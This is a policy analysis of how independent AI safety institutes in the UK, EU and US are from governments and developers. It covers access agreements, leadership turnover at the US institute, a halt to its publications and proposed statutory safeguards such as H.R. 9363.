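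In November 2026 the House of Commons business committee called for an AI safety bill and a new regulator. The regulator would be separate from the institute, which would continue to supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If the government accepted the committee's proposals, developers would face binding rules, but the institute's director would not necessarily gain a protected term. A private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI is also before Parliament, though Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes it as unlikely to progress without the government's support.

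### The EU AI Office can fine developers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it by an internal decision in January 2024. The AI Act, passed later that year, gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission enforces them through the Office.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

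In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the rules on general-purpose models, but it was still bound by those rules. By contrast, a developer that declines to work with the UK AISI has no obligation to it.

The Commission is a regulator under the OECD's definition, but its AI Office is not an independent regulator. The Office's director answers to more senior officials and, through them, to a commissioner whose job also includes promoting Europe's AI industry. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce other parts of it to act independently and impartially, but it sets no such rule for the Office. It does require the members of a scientific panel, who can alert the Office to a dangerous model, to be independent of developers.

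The Office is protected from national governments by the Commission's independence. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, and the European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds majority. The Commission has imposed large competition fines under these protections for decades. But commissioners also handle trade and industrial policy, and the US government has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. If the commissioners decided to enforce the rules less strictly against American developers to get a trade deal, the Office's staff would have no legal way to resist.

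### Access that a company can withdraw

Most regulators rely on companies for information, but they can usually punish a company that refuses to provide it. An institute with voluntary agreements has to consider whether publishing a critical finding will lose it access to the next model. Suppose it expects to test six more models from one developer, and each test is equally valuable to the public. If publishing a flaw that the developer wants kept quiet raises the chance that the developer ends the agreement by 10 percentage points, the institute loses 0.6 of a test on average. Publishing is worthwhile only if the finding is more valuable to the public than that.

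An institute that cannot demand access may lose future tests if it is candid, so it has more to lose when a close and productive relationship with a developer promises many more tests. A regulator that can demand access does not face this risk. Outsiders can't see how the institute weighed the risk, so they may doubt a favourable report even if it is honest.

Developers also lose something if they withdraw, because the institute finds weaknesses for them without charge and a company that suddenly stops cooperating after a bad report invites suspicion. The little evidence available suggests that the UK AISI has not had to stay quiet to keep its access. After it publicly reported the August incident involving OpenAI's model, OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, before release.

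De Zoete told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model therefore looks more like compliance with its own government than retaliation for criticism.

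For an institute outside the US, voluntary access depends on the American government as well as on the company. A US official said the review had always been the policy for new frontier models, although the UK AISI had received the original Mythos in time to publish its findings within a week of the announcement. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list all of them. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

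An institute that lost all voluntary access could still test released models as a paying customer, and it could download *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained model. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without voluntary access could therefore track the technology, but it would be several months behind on the most dangerous skills and could no longer warn anyone before a release.

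The EU's legal power would not have solved the problem of Mythos 5.1 either. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply when a provider puts a model on the EU market, so they probably do not cover a model available only to American organisations. A government can make access a condition of selling in its market, which gives larger markets more leverage, but it cannot compel a foreign company to export a model that the company's own government wants to keep at home.

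### Does closeness to government give the UK institute influence?

Transformer attributes part of the UK AISI's influence to its links with the rest of government. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. In September 2026 the government made her the institute's vice-chair and gave her a second post in the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

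Events in November support Transformer's claim. On the 29th the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, had asked the institute to publish it. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. A regulator at arm's length would normally have needed longer to get a prime minister's attention.

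The UK AISI's money, staff and early access to models could also explain much of its influence. Transformer notes that developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AISI and none found by the US institute. Ministers might listen to such a body wherever it sat. Being close to political leaders achieves little without their support. The US institute's staff now report informally to a White House office, AP found, but the institute has stopped publishing its research.

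By the end of November the institute's warnings had influenced the prime minister's speeches and helped to shape Britain's diplomacy, but they had not led to any law requiring developers to submit models or fix faults. The directors' letter also suited Burnham, who had been promoting the institute abroad since September. Its blunt statement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" was a criticism of the state of the technology, not of the government.

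A finding that embarrassed ministers would be a harder test, and one is more likely now that the institute is in the Cabinet Office, which also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office had just chosen for government departments, the same ministers would be responsible for the purchase, the institute's budget and the decision on whether to publish.

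## What happened to the US AI safety institute in 2025 and 2026?

The US AI safety institute's first director left in February 2025. The White House reportedly removed another director in April 2026 after four days in the job, and a third resigned that July after three months. The institute also changed its name twice and stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. Its budget stayed at $10 million a year, and its staff kept testing models. The institute is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, so the administration needed no new law to make these changes.

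### A new name in 2025

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. She had worked in Biden's White House, and people in such posts often leave with the administration that chose them, so her departure is weak evidence of pressure.

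In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He accused earlier officials of using national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Its new task was to evaluate and enhance American AI innovation while keeping commercial systems secure.

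The change of purpose affected daily work less than Lutnick's words suggested. The Biden-era agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, and Transformer reports that testing and research went on much as before. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave CAISI extra tasks, including evaluations of Chinese models.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*.

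There are two accounts of how Burns lost the job. The Washington Post reported the first, citing anonymous sources, and Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days on the Job* (2026) quotes it. The second is the Commerce Department's, which Mitchell's article reports.

| | The Washington Post's sources | The Commerce Department's account |
|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started work? | Yes, on Monday 20 April | He was still in the onboarding process |
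| Who ended his appointment? | The White House, on Thursday 23 April | The department |
| Why? | Officials objected to his past work at Anthropic | The department "decided to move in a different direction" and chose Chris Fall |

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because a new employee can still be filling in forms in the first week. The department did not say why it changed its mind or whether the White House had asked it to. Mitchell's article at first said that Burns would leave CAISI, and a correction notes that it no longer says so. The correction fits the department's position that he had not formally taken over, but it doesn't show who made the decision.

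The Post's version seems more likely. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason (the article also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The department also changed its account of Fall's appointment. In April its spokesman presented Fall as the next director, who would bring "the scientific leadership needed". In July a Commerce official said the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. A temporary appointment fits a sudden removal better than a considered choice between two candidates. However, the evidence for the motive still comes from anonymous officials.

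The White House could have had a legitimate reason to object, since Burns would have overseen tests of models from his former employer and its competitors. The usual remedy is for the official to stay out of decisions about the former employer. Industry experience was not a bar in general, since CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, summarises the Post as saying that the White House acted after it realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic in particular.

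Burns had been at work for four days and had few grounds to contest the removal in court. No law protects the holder of the post from dismissal, and new federal employees usually serve a probationary year with few rights of appeal. If the post had a for-cause clause like the FTC's, the White House would have had to allege neglect or misconduct.

### The order to stop publishing

The same Wall Street Journal article, from June 2026, is the earliest account of the halt to publication. It reports that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented an executive order Trump had signed the week before. The order was meant to give the government more visibility into models before their release.

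The Journal attributes the instruction to people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, and said the whole administration was working closely together. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press wrote on 8 November that CAISI was still not publishing. Outsiders can be fairly sure that publication stopped, but less sure who ordered it and why.

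The stated reason suggested a short pause, but by November the halt had lasted about five months and nobody had announced an end date. The Journal's sources instead attributed it to a contest over who controls model testing. Some officials thought the executive order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, and saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. A national security memo that the White House published at about the same time named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. No outlet reported that a particular assessment had embarrassed the government or a company.

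White House officials had already intervened in CAISI's public statements. In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company on testing. According to the Journal, the White House told CAISI to take the announcement down until the executive order was ready. Transformer reported only that the Commerce Department removed the text from its website without explanation.

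Some secrecy is justified, since attackers can use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to choose which model to use. But a testing body can leave out the dangerous details and still publish its general conclusions. A complete halt to publication also hides the reassuring results, so outsiders cannot tell which models passed.

Cairncross worked in the White House and CAISI answered to the commerce secretary, but a report by The Information in October, which Reuters summarised and CNA carried, may explain why he could give this instruction. A senior Commerce official told The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to help manage the institute. If that is right, the White House helped run CAISI from about the month Burns left.

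### An acting head with no deadline

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The department had not done so by 8 November and does not appear to have done so by the start of December.

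The department can leave the institute's director post unfilled indefinitely. The director does not need Senate approval, so the 1998 law that limits how long officials may act in Senate-confirmed posts does not apply. That law had put pressure on the White House to nominate a director for CISA, the cybersecurity agency. There is no such pressure at the institute, and senators do not get to question a nominee.

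Raman also runs NIST, which has a budget of more than $1 billion. The institute's $10 million is less than 1% of that. He can sign documents and approve spending, but he is unlikely to have much time to argue with the White House about one small unit. He is also a presidential appointee whom Trump can dismiss.

The institute's turnover is very high by the measure researchers use for central banks. Three departures in the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026 give a rate of about 1.6 a year, nearly double the 0.83 of Turkey's central bank between 2019 and 2024. If Burns never formally started, as the department maintains, the rate is about 1.0. Kelly left soon after a change of president, the White House probably forced Burns out, and Fall left for unknown reasons.

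### From CAISI to CAISSI

In autumn 2026 Trump told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. NIST's web page on its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second renaming is weaker evidence about the institute than the first, because the president's instruction covered the whole government.

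The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal AI policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. None of the leaders Trump named is from CAISI.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who asked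 for anonymity to protect staff still working there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

Both reports describe a change in the same direction, but one describes a plan to move three people and the other an informal arrangement that may cover more. The October account came partly from a White House official who had a reason to present the change as better coordination. Neither report shows that anyone has altered a finding. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the White House might mute or change results to suit the technology industry.

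Informal reporting lines are also hard for outsiders to check, because there may be no written order that Congress can request or a journalist can quote. The Commerce Department has an inspector general who can audit its units, but the White House has none. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office also declined to produce key documents on the voluntary framework for testing models, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

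Cairncross lost his job around 20 November. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Trump supported dismissing him because he lacked the credentials for the work. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Defense Department's chief information officer. She could lift the halt on publication, but nobody has said whether she will, or whether she will take over his role in managing CAISSI.

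Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies and the government's own use of AI among the subjects Democrats have promised to investigate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety, although a caucus cannot compel anyone to testify.

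### The same $10 million

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If prices rose by 3% a year, close to the recent American rate, the institute lost about 6% of its buying power between fiscal 2024 and 2026, although no one voted for a cut.

If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the appropriation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, and the loss to inflation would equal just over two jobs. The true loss is probably larger, because pay at AI companies has been rising much faster than prices. Kratsios told a House committee in July that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the institute needed resources to bring in talented people for short periods of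 service.

The two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund more than offsets inflation while it lasts, but a loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and in November the Associated Press still reported the allocation as $10 million a year. The House bill that would give the institute a basis in law would also authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate vote. Another year at $10 million would bring the loss of buying power to about 8.5%, on the same assumption about prices.

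### Does closeness to the White House help?

Some people see the move towards the White House as good for CAISSI because it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer complained in July that nobody in the government or at the AI companies had to listen to the institute. Its staff might find it easier to get others to listen if they talk to the president's advisers every week.

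The government's decisions on new models in June 2026 are the best available test. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 do something alarming, and Amazon raised its concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lutnick then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took the models offline. In PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a reporter said many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's findings thought the government had overreacted.

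The institute was the government's main body for testing such models, but it seems to have had little part in the decision. Transformer reports that the institute apparently tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and that Fall was briefed on what the model could do. It attributes the outcome to a struggle between Bessent, Lutnick, the president's chief of staff, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* lists the officials running AI policy and mentions Fall only as holding technical meetings while Lutnick negotiated abroad. Transformer says the institute was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

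The institute may have had more influence on how the Anthropic dispute ended, because its tests could have given Lutnick a reason to lift the controls. He lifted them after two to three weeks, saying that the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI could no longer publish its assessments, so the public learned its conclusion from Anthropic.

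If The Information's account is correct, Cairncross and Kratsios had been invited to help manage CAISI about two months before these decisions. That connection gave the institute no visible influence over the decisions. The following month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV notes that CAISI was not among the participants.

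Supporters of the October plan can fairly reply that inviting two busy officials is not the same as moving staff into the building, and that the White House wants to fix the very confusion seen in June. They can also point to CAISSI's role in the voluntary framework for testing models before release, and to a House hearing where Kratsios, one of CAISSI's reported co-managers, agreed that it could benefit from more resources. The money had not arrived by November, and no decision on a major model has yet shown whether the new arrangement works better.

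OpenAI's support for the institute is harder to interpret. In June the company called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked to officials about preserving the unit's power. It may think that CAISI's testers are good. It also has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian body that tests models by agreement over security agencies that might delay a release.

Even if closeness to the government brings influence, it would not make the institute's findings more believable to outsiders. Advisers can be very useful to a president because they report in private. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. An institute that reports in private can help the government make decisions, but other countries, customers and voters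 have to rely on the government's account of what the institute found.

### Which lever did the work?

| Date | Change | Means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | First director leaves | Appointment | Public; no sign of force |
| June 2025 | New name and purpose | Instruction | Official announcement |
| April 2026 | Burns leaves after four days | Dismissal | Disputed |
| June 2026 | Publication stops | Instruction | Halt well supported; its author known only from anonymous sources |
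| July 2026 | Fall resigns; Raman becomes acting head | Vacancy | Official announcement; no reason given |
| Autumn 2026 | New name, CAISSI | Instruction | Public |
| October and November 2026 | Staff report to the White House | Instruction | Anonymous officials |
| Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year | Budget | Public |

The largest change, the end of public reports, did not require control over appointments, tenure or budget. The White House appears to have told the institute to stop publishing them, and it did. To change an independent regulator's decisions, a government usually has to use its control over the regulator's leaders or budget, but an office inside a department has to follow lawful orders.

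The vacancy did not cause the halt, because Fall was still director when publication stopped. Nor did a shortage of money, since the appropriation was the same as when CAISI was publishing. The small budget still mattered, because with so few staff and no fee income the institute had nothing to bargain with, and the White House could offer the prospect of more money.

Burns's removal may have mattered more than the four days suggest, because Fall took the job knowing what had happened to the previous choice. The order to stop publishing came within two months. Fall may have agreed with the order or seen no point in resisting it. The Court of Justice of the European Union worried about this kind of anticipatory obedience in the Hungarian case, and it is just as hard to observe here. Fall has not publicly explained his resignation.

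Hungary, Spain and Mexico had to change their laws before they could abolish or remake their regulators. The US institute had no statute of its own, no fixed term for its head and no for-cause protection. The only real obstacles to abolishing or remaking it were staff who might leave, companies that wanted it to continue and members of Congress who asked questions. These may help explain why the administration reduced the institute's public role without closing it.

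## Which safeguards would protect an AI safety institute, and what would each cost?

American lawmakers have mostly sought to protect the US institute by statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing in early 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk. White House science director Michael Kratsios agreed that the institute should have a basis in law. On 18 June Obernolte introduced a bill to provide one, H.R. 9363, with a Democrat and three other Republicans as co-sponsors.

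### A statute

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the committee's vote, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. This would be the institute's fourth name. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's head, would appoint a director who "has the experience" for the job. The director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

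Under voluntary agreements with developers, the center would test models for risks such as cyberattacks and assistance with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also assess foreign models and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. The director would have no power to make or enforce rules. Comparing the text with the events of 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how much protection it would give.

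| Event | What H.R. 9363 would have changed |
|---|---|
| New name and purpose | Congress would have had to agree to a lasting change |
| Removal of Collin Burns after four days | Nothing, since the director could still be dismissed at will |
| Halt to publication | Little, since the director "may" publish evaluations but need not |
| Acting head since July 2026 | Little, since the three-month deadline covers only the first appointment |
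| Staff reporting to the White House | Nothing, though the director would gain a seat in White House discussions |
| $10 million a year | Congress could vote up to $20 million, but would not have to |

Transformer argues that a statute would help protect the institute from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. H.R. 9363 would protect it much more against abolition than against influence.

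A body created by statute still needs funding every year. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on science. In 1995 a new majority stopped funding the office and it closed, although Congress never repealed the law. A rival bill for the AI institute (text on the tracking site Bill Sponsor) would have NIST set up the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

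H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte thinks the institute needs about $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer reports that a House rule stops such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million here. At $250,000 per specialist, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, with nothing left for computing. The larger sum would slightly exceed the British institute's annual budget.

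The bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte also proposed removing that cap, then withdrew the proposal.

In return for these benefits, the bill would bar the institute from publishing a developer's information without the developer's consent, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These limits would encourage companies to share information. But if a company's documents revealed a dangerous flaw, a regulator would have to find evidence of it elsewhere.

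The law would also expire five years after enactment. If the president signed it in December 2026, it would end in December 2031, the third year of the next president's term. An expiry date lets Congress update duties that new technology has made outdated, but it also lets a future Congress close the institute by not renewing the law.

### A panel to choose the director

An independent panel can make a poor appointment more embarrassing, as ministers found when one rejected Paul Dacre for chair of Ofcom. In the United States, too, a panel could only recommend candidates, because the Constitution lets Congress give the appointment of inferior officers only to the president, a department head or a court.

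In 1945 Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, proposed that a board of eminent volunteers choose the director of a new research agency. Senator Harley Kilgore objected that this would give public power to people who did not answer to the president. President Truman vetoed the plan in 1947 (Wagner and Olds, 2026, *How Much Should Politics Influence Science, and Vice Versa?*). In 1950 Congress passed a law that left the choice of director to the president, with the Senate's consent.

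For an AI institute, a panel's most useful task might be to settle conflicts of interest before an appointment. It could have examined Burns's work at Anthropic, listed the decisions he had to stay out of and published its reasons. The White House could still have removed him, but it would have been harder to claim that it had only just learned of his past employer. The panel's own members would pose a similar problem, since many people qualified to judge a testing expert have worked for AI companies or received money from them.

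Congress could instead require Senate confirmation. The nominee would then face public questions, and the law would limit how long an acting head could serve. But confirmation could be delayed, as it was at CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

An appointment panel matters more if the law also protects the director's tenure. Ennser-Jedenastik found that European governments appointed more allies to better-protected posts.

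### A fixed term, and the National Science Board

On 24 April 2026, the day after Burns reportedly lost his job, the White House personnel office emailed all 22 serving members of the National Science Board to say their positions were "terminated, effective immediately". The board sets policy for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, and advises Congress and the president. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) describes it as a statutory board of 24 part-time experts with six-year terms.

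The terms were staggered in three groups of eight, ending two years apart, so a president could normally fill 16 seats in four years. The emails dismissed every sitting member in one afternoon, including several Trump had reappointed in his first term. The law set the length of members' terms but listed no grounds for dismissal, so they had little to rely on except the Supreme Court's 1958 ruling that Congress can protect officials from removal without saying so explicitly. *Slaughter* weakened that precedent two months after the emails.

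The emails gave no reason. Salon's *Trump's latest science purge could bring major risks, experts say* (2026) reports that the White House later cited *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), saying the case "raised constitutional questions" about whether people the Senate had not confirmed could use the board's powers. The concern has some basis, because a 2012 law ended the requirement for Senate confirmation and the board does more than advise.

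But *Arthrex* is a poor reason to dismiss every member of the Science Board. The case concerned patent judges whose decisions no Senate-confirmed official could review. The Court let the judges stay and gave the Patent Office's director the power to review their decisions. If the board had the same defect, a similar change could have fixed it. New members appointed in the same way would still have the defect. In Mother Jones' *The folly of Trump taking a "wrecking ball"* (2026), the lawyer Lauren Kurtz called the argument "more of a smoke screen" than a plausible legal case.

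The board had planned to meet the following week to finish a report on the state of American science. In May, Democrats in both chambers objected to the dismissals and thousands of scientists signed a letter calling for the members' return, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers, Former NSF Leaders Push Trump Administration to Restore Science Board*. Former heads of the foundation and the board asked the White House to seat a qualified new board quickly. The members' scientific standing brought them support but did not get them reinstated.

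A fixed term would give the director of an AI institute little protection without limits on dismissal, but those limits would also prevent a government from replacing a director merely for falling behind. Someone who was a good choice in 2027 might know too little about the systems of 2031. A three- or four-year term would reduce that risk, but the director would have to think sooner about the next job, which might be with a developer.

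A less restrictive rule would require the government to explain a dismissal in advance. US law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who audits a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. That September, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued.

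### Authority or tenure in US law

Congress might be able to protect the head of a testing body from removal if the body cannot force companies to do anything. In 1935 the Supreme Court protected an officer "who exercises no part of the executive power", but *Slaughter* overruled whatever remained of that decision. A testing body would therefore have to rely on *Slaughter*'s description of executive power as carrying out a mandate "against private parties". An institute does not do that when it tests models with the developers' consent.

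The argument has weak points. The Court identified one kind of executive power but did not say it was the only kind. Roberts allowed for independent bodies that investigate and inform, but he was discussing help for Congress, whereas the US institute helps the president's own departments. A judge could also treat some of the institute's tests, such as those of Anthropic's safeguards during the export-control dispute, as part of enforcing the law against a company.

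If that argument failed, the director might qualify for protection as an inferior officer. Before *Slaughter*, the Court accepted limits on dismissing inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority", and it did not expressly withdraw that exception in *Slaughter*. The head of a small testing office has a narrow task and answers to NIST. But under H.R. 9363 the director would also help to define which AI systems the law covers, set up the agreements with developers and run the office. A court could treat some of those duties as policymaking or administration.

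Making the director more independent in other ways could weaken the claim that the director is an inferior officer. Under *Arthrex*, an official has too much power to be an inferior officer if no Senate-confirmed superior can review their binding decisions. If Congress barred the commerce secretary from overruling the director's binding decisions, it would have to treat the director as a senior officer, whom the president could dismiss under *Slaughter*. A finding with no legal effect may avoid the problem because there is no binding decision to review.

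It is also unclear who could carry out a dismissal. Normally the official who appoints an inferior officer can remove them, and here that would be the commerce secretary. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether a president could do it directly. Even if not, the president could tell the secretary to do it and dismiss a secretary who refused. In 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor, although a regulation protected him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order, but the next official in line obeyed. The regulation made the dismissal very damaging to Nixon politically, but Cox still lost his job.

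Several proposals would give the government more power over AI developers. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published as a draft in June 2026, would move the institute out of NIST and let it license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

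The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The review would take 30 days, or 60 with an extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, unless the agency missed its deadline.

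| Power over developers | Proposal | Could the head keep protection from dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Test by agreement and report | H.R. 9363 | Possibly, although the bill offers none |
| License the developers' auditors | Great American AI Act draft | Unlikely |
| Demand access and hold up a release | American AI Security Act (NSA) | No |
| Suspend work on a model | FRONTIER Act (commerce secretary) | No |

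Crowell & Moring also list a proposal by Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic senator-elect, for an independent AI safety agency. Congress could make such an agency separate from every department, but if the agency regulated companies, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, can give one body both regulatory powers and a protected board, as it did with Ofcom.

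Congress could protect the head of a body that tests AI systems and publishes the results, and leave licences and fines to an agency under the president's control. It has divided transport safety in a similar way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and issues recommendations, and regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration decide whether to act. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, so the department cannot ignore it without leaving a record.

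The board also shows how uncertain this arrangement now is. Its members have fixed terms and for-cause protection, yet Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. Even a ruling against Brown would not settle whether members of a voluntary testing body could have the same protection, because the board can issue subpoenas and such a body could not.

### Money that outlasts a budget year

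Congress could give the institute money for several years at once, so that a single bad budget would not force it to lose specialists. The closure of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting showed that a new majority can cancel such money, but it would have to vote to do so. The drawback is that legislators would have fewer chances to correct a badly run institute. The 2027 to 2032 figures in H.R. 9363 would not provide this security.

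A levy on developers would spare taxpayers, but very few companies would pay it. If five developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid toward the budget of the savings-bank regulator that failed to act on the bank's problems. Congress could weaken that dependence by setting each company's payment with a formula, based for example on its spending on computing, so that nobody could bargain over the amount. It could also spread the levy over cloud providers and large business users, although they would object that they had not created the risk.

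An institute that collected a compulsory levy would be acting against private parties, so it could lose its best argument for protecting its head from removal. The Treasury could collect the money instead, but the government could then withhold it, as it did with fees meant for Brazil's electricity regulator. The law would need to set the amount and release the money automatically. Russell Vought was able to request no money for the consumer bureau because Congress had let its director choose the amount.

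### A duty to publish

None of the safeguards on tenure or money would have directly prevented the halt to publication in June 2026. A law could prevent another halt by requiring the institute to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release. The law could let the institute leave out details that would help attackers, as long as it sent the full report to the relevant committees of Congress.

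Evidence from the budget process suggests that a duty to publish can work, although slowly. Outside groups had to sue before the White House budget office restored its website of apportionments. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that voters could sue over information they claimed a statute entitled them to see. People outside the government, whom the president cannot dismiss, may therefore be able to enforce a duty to publish. H.R. 9363 only permits publication, so it would give them no such duty to enforce.

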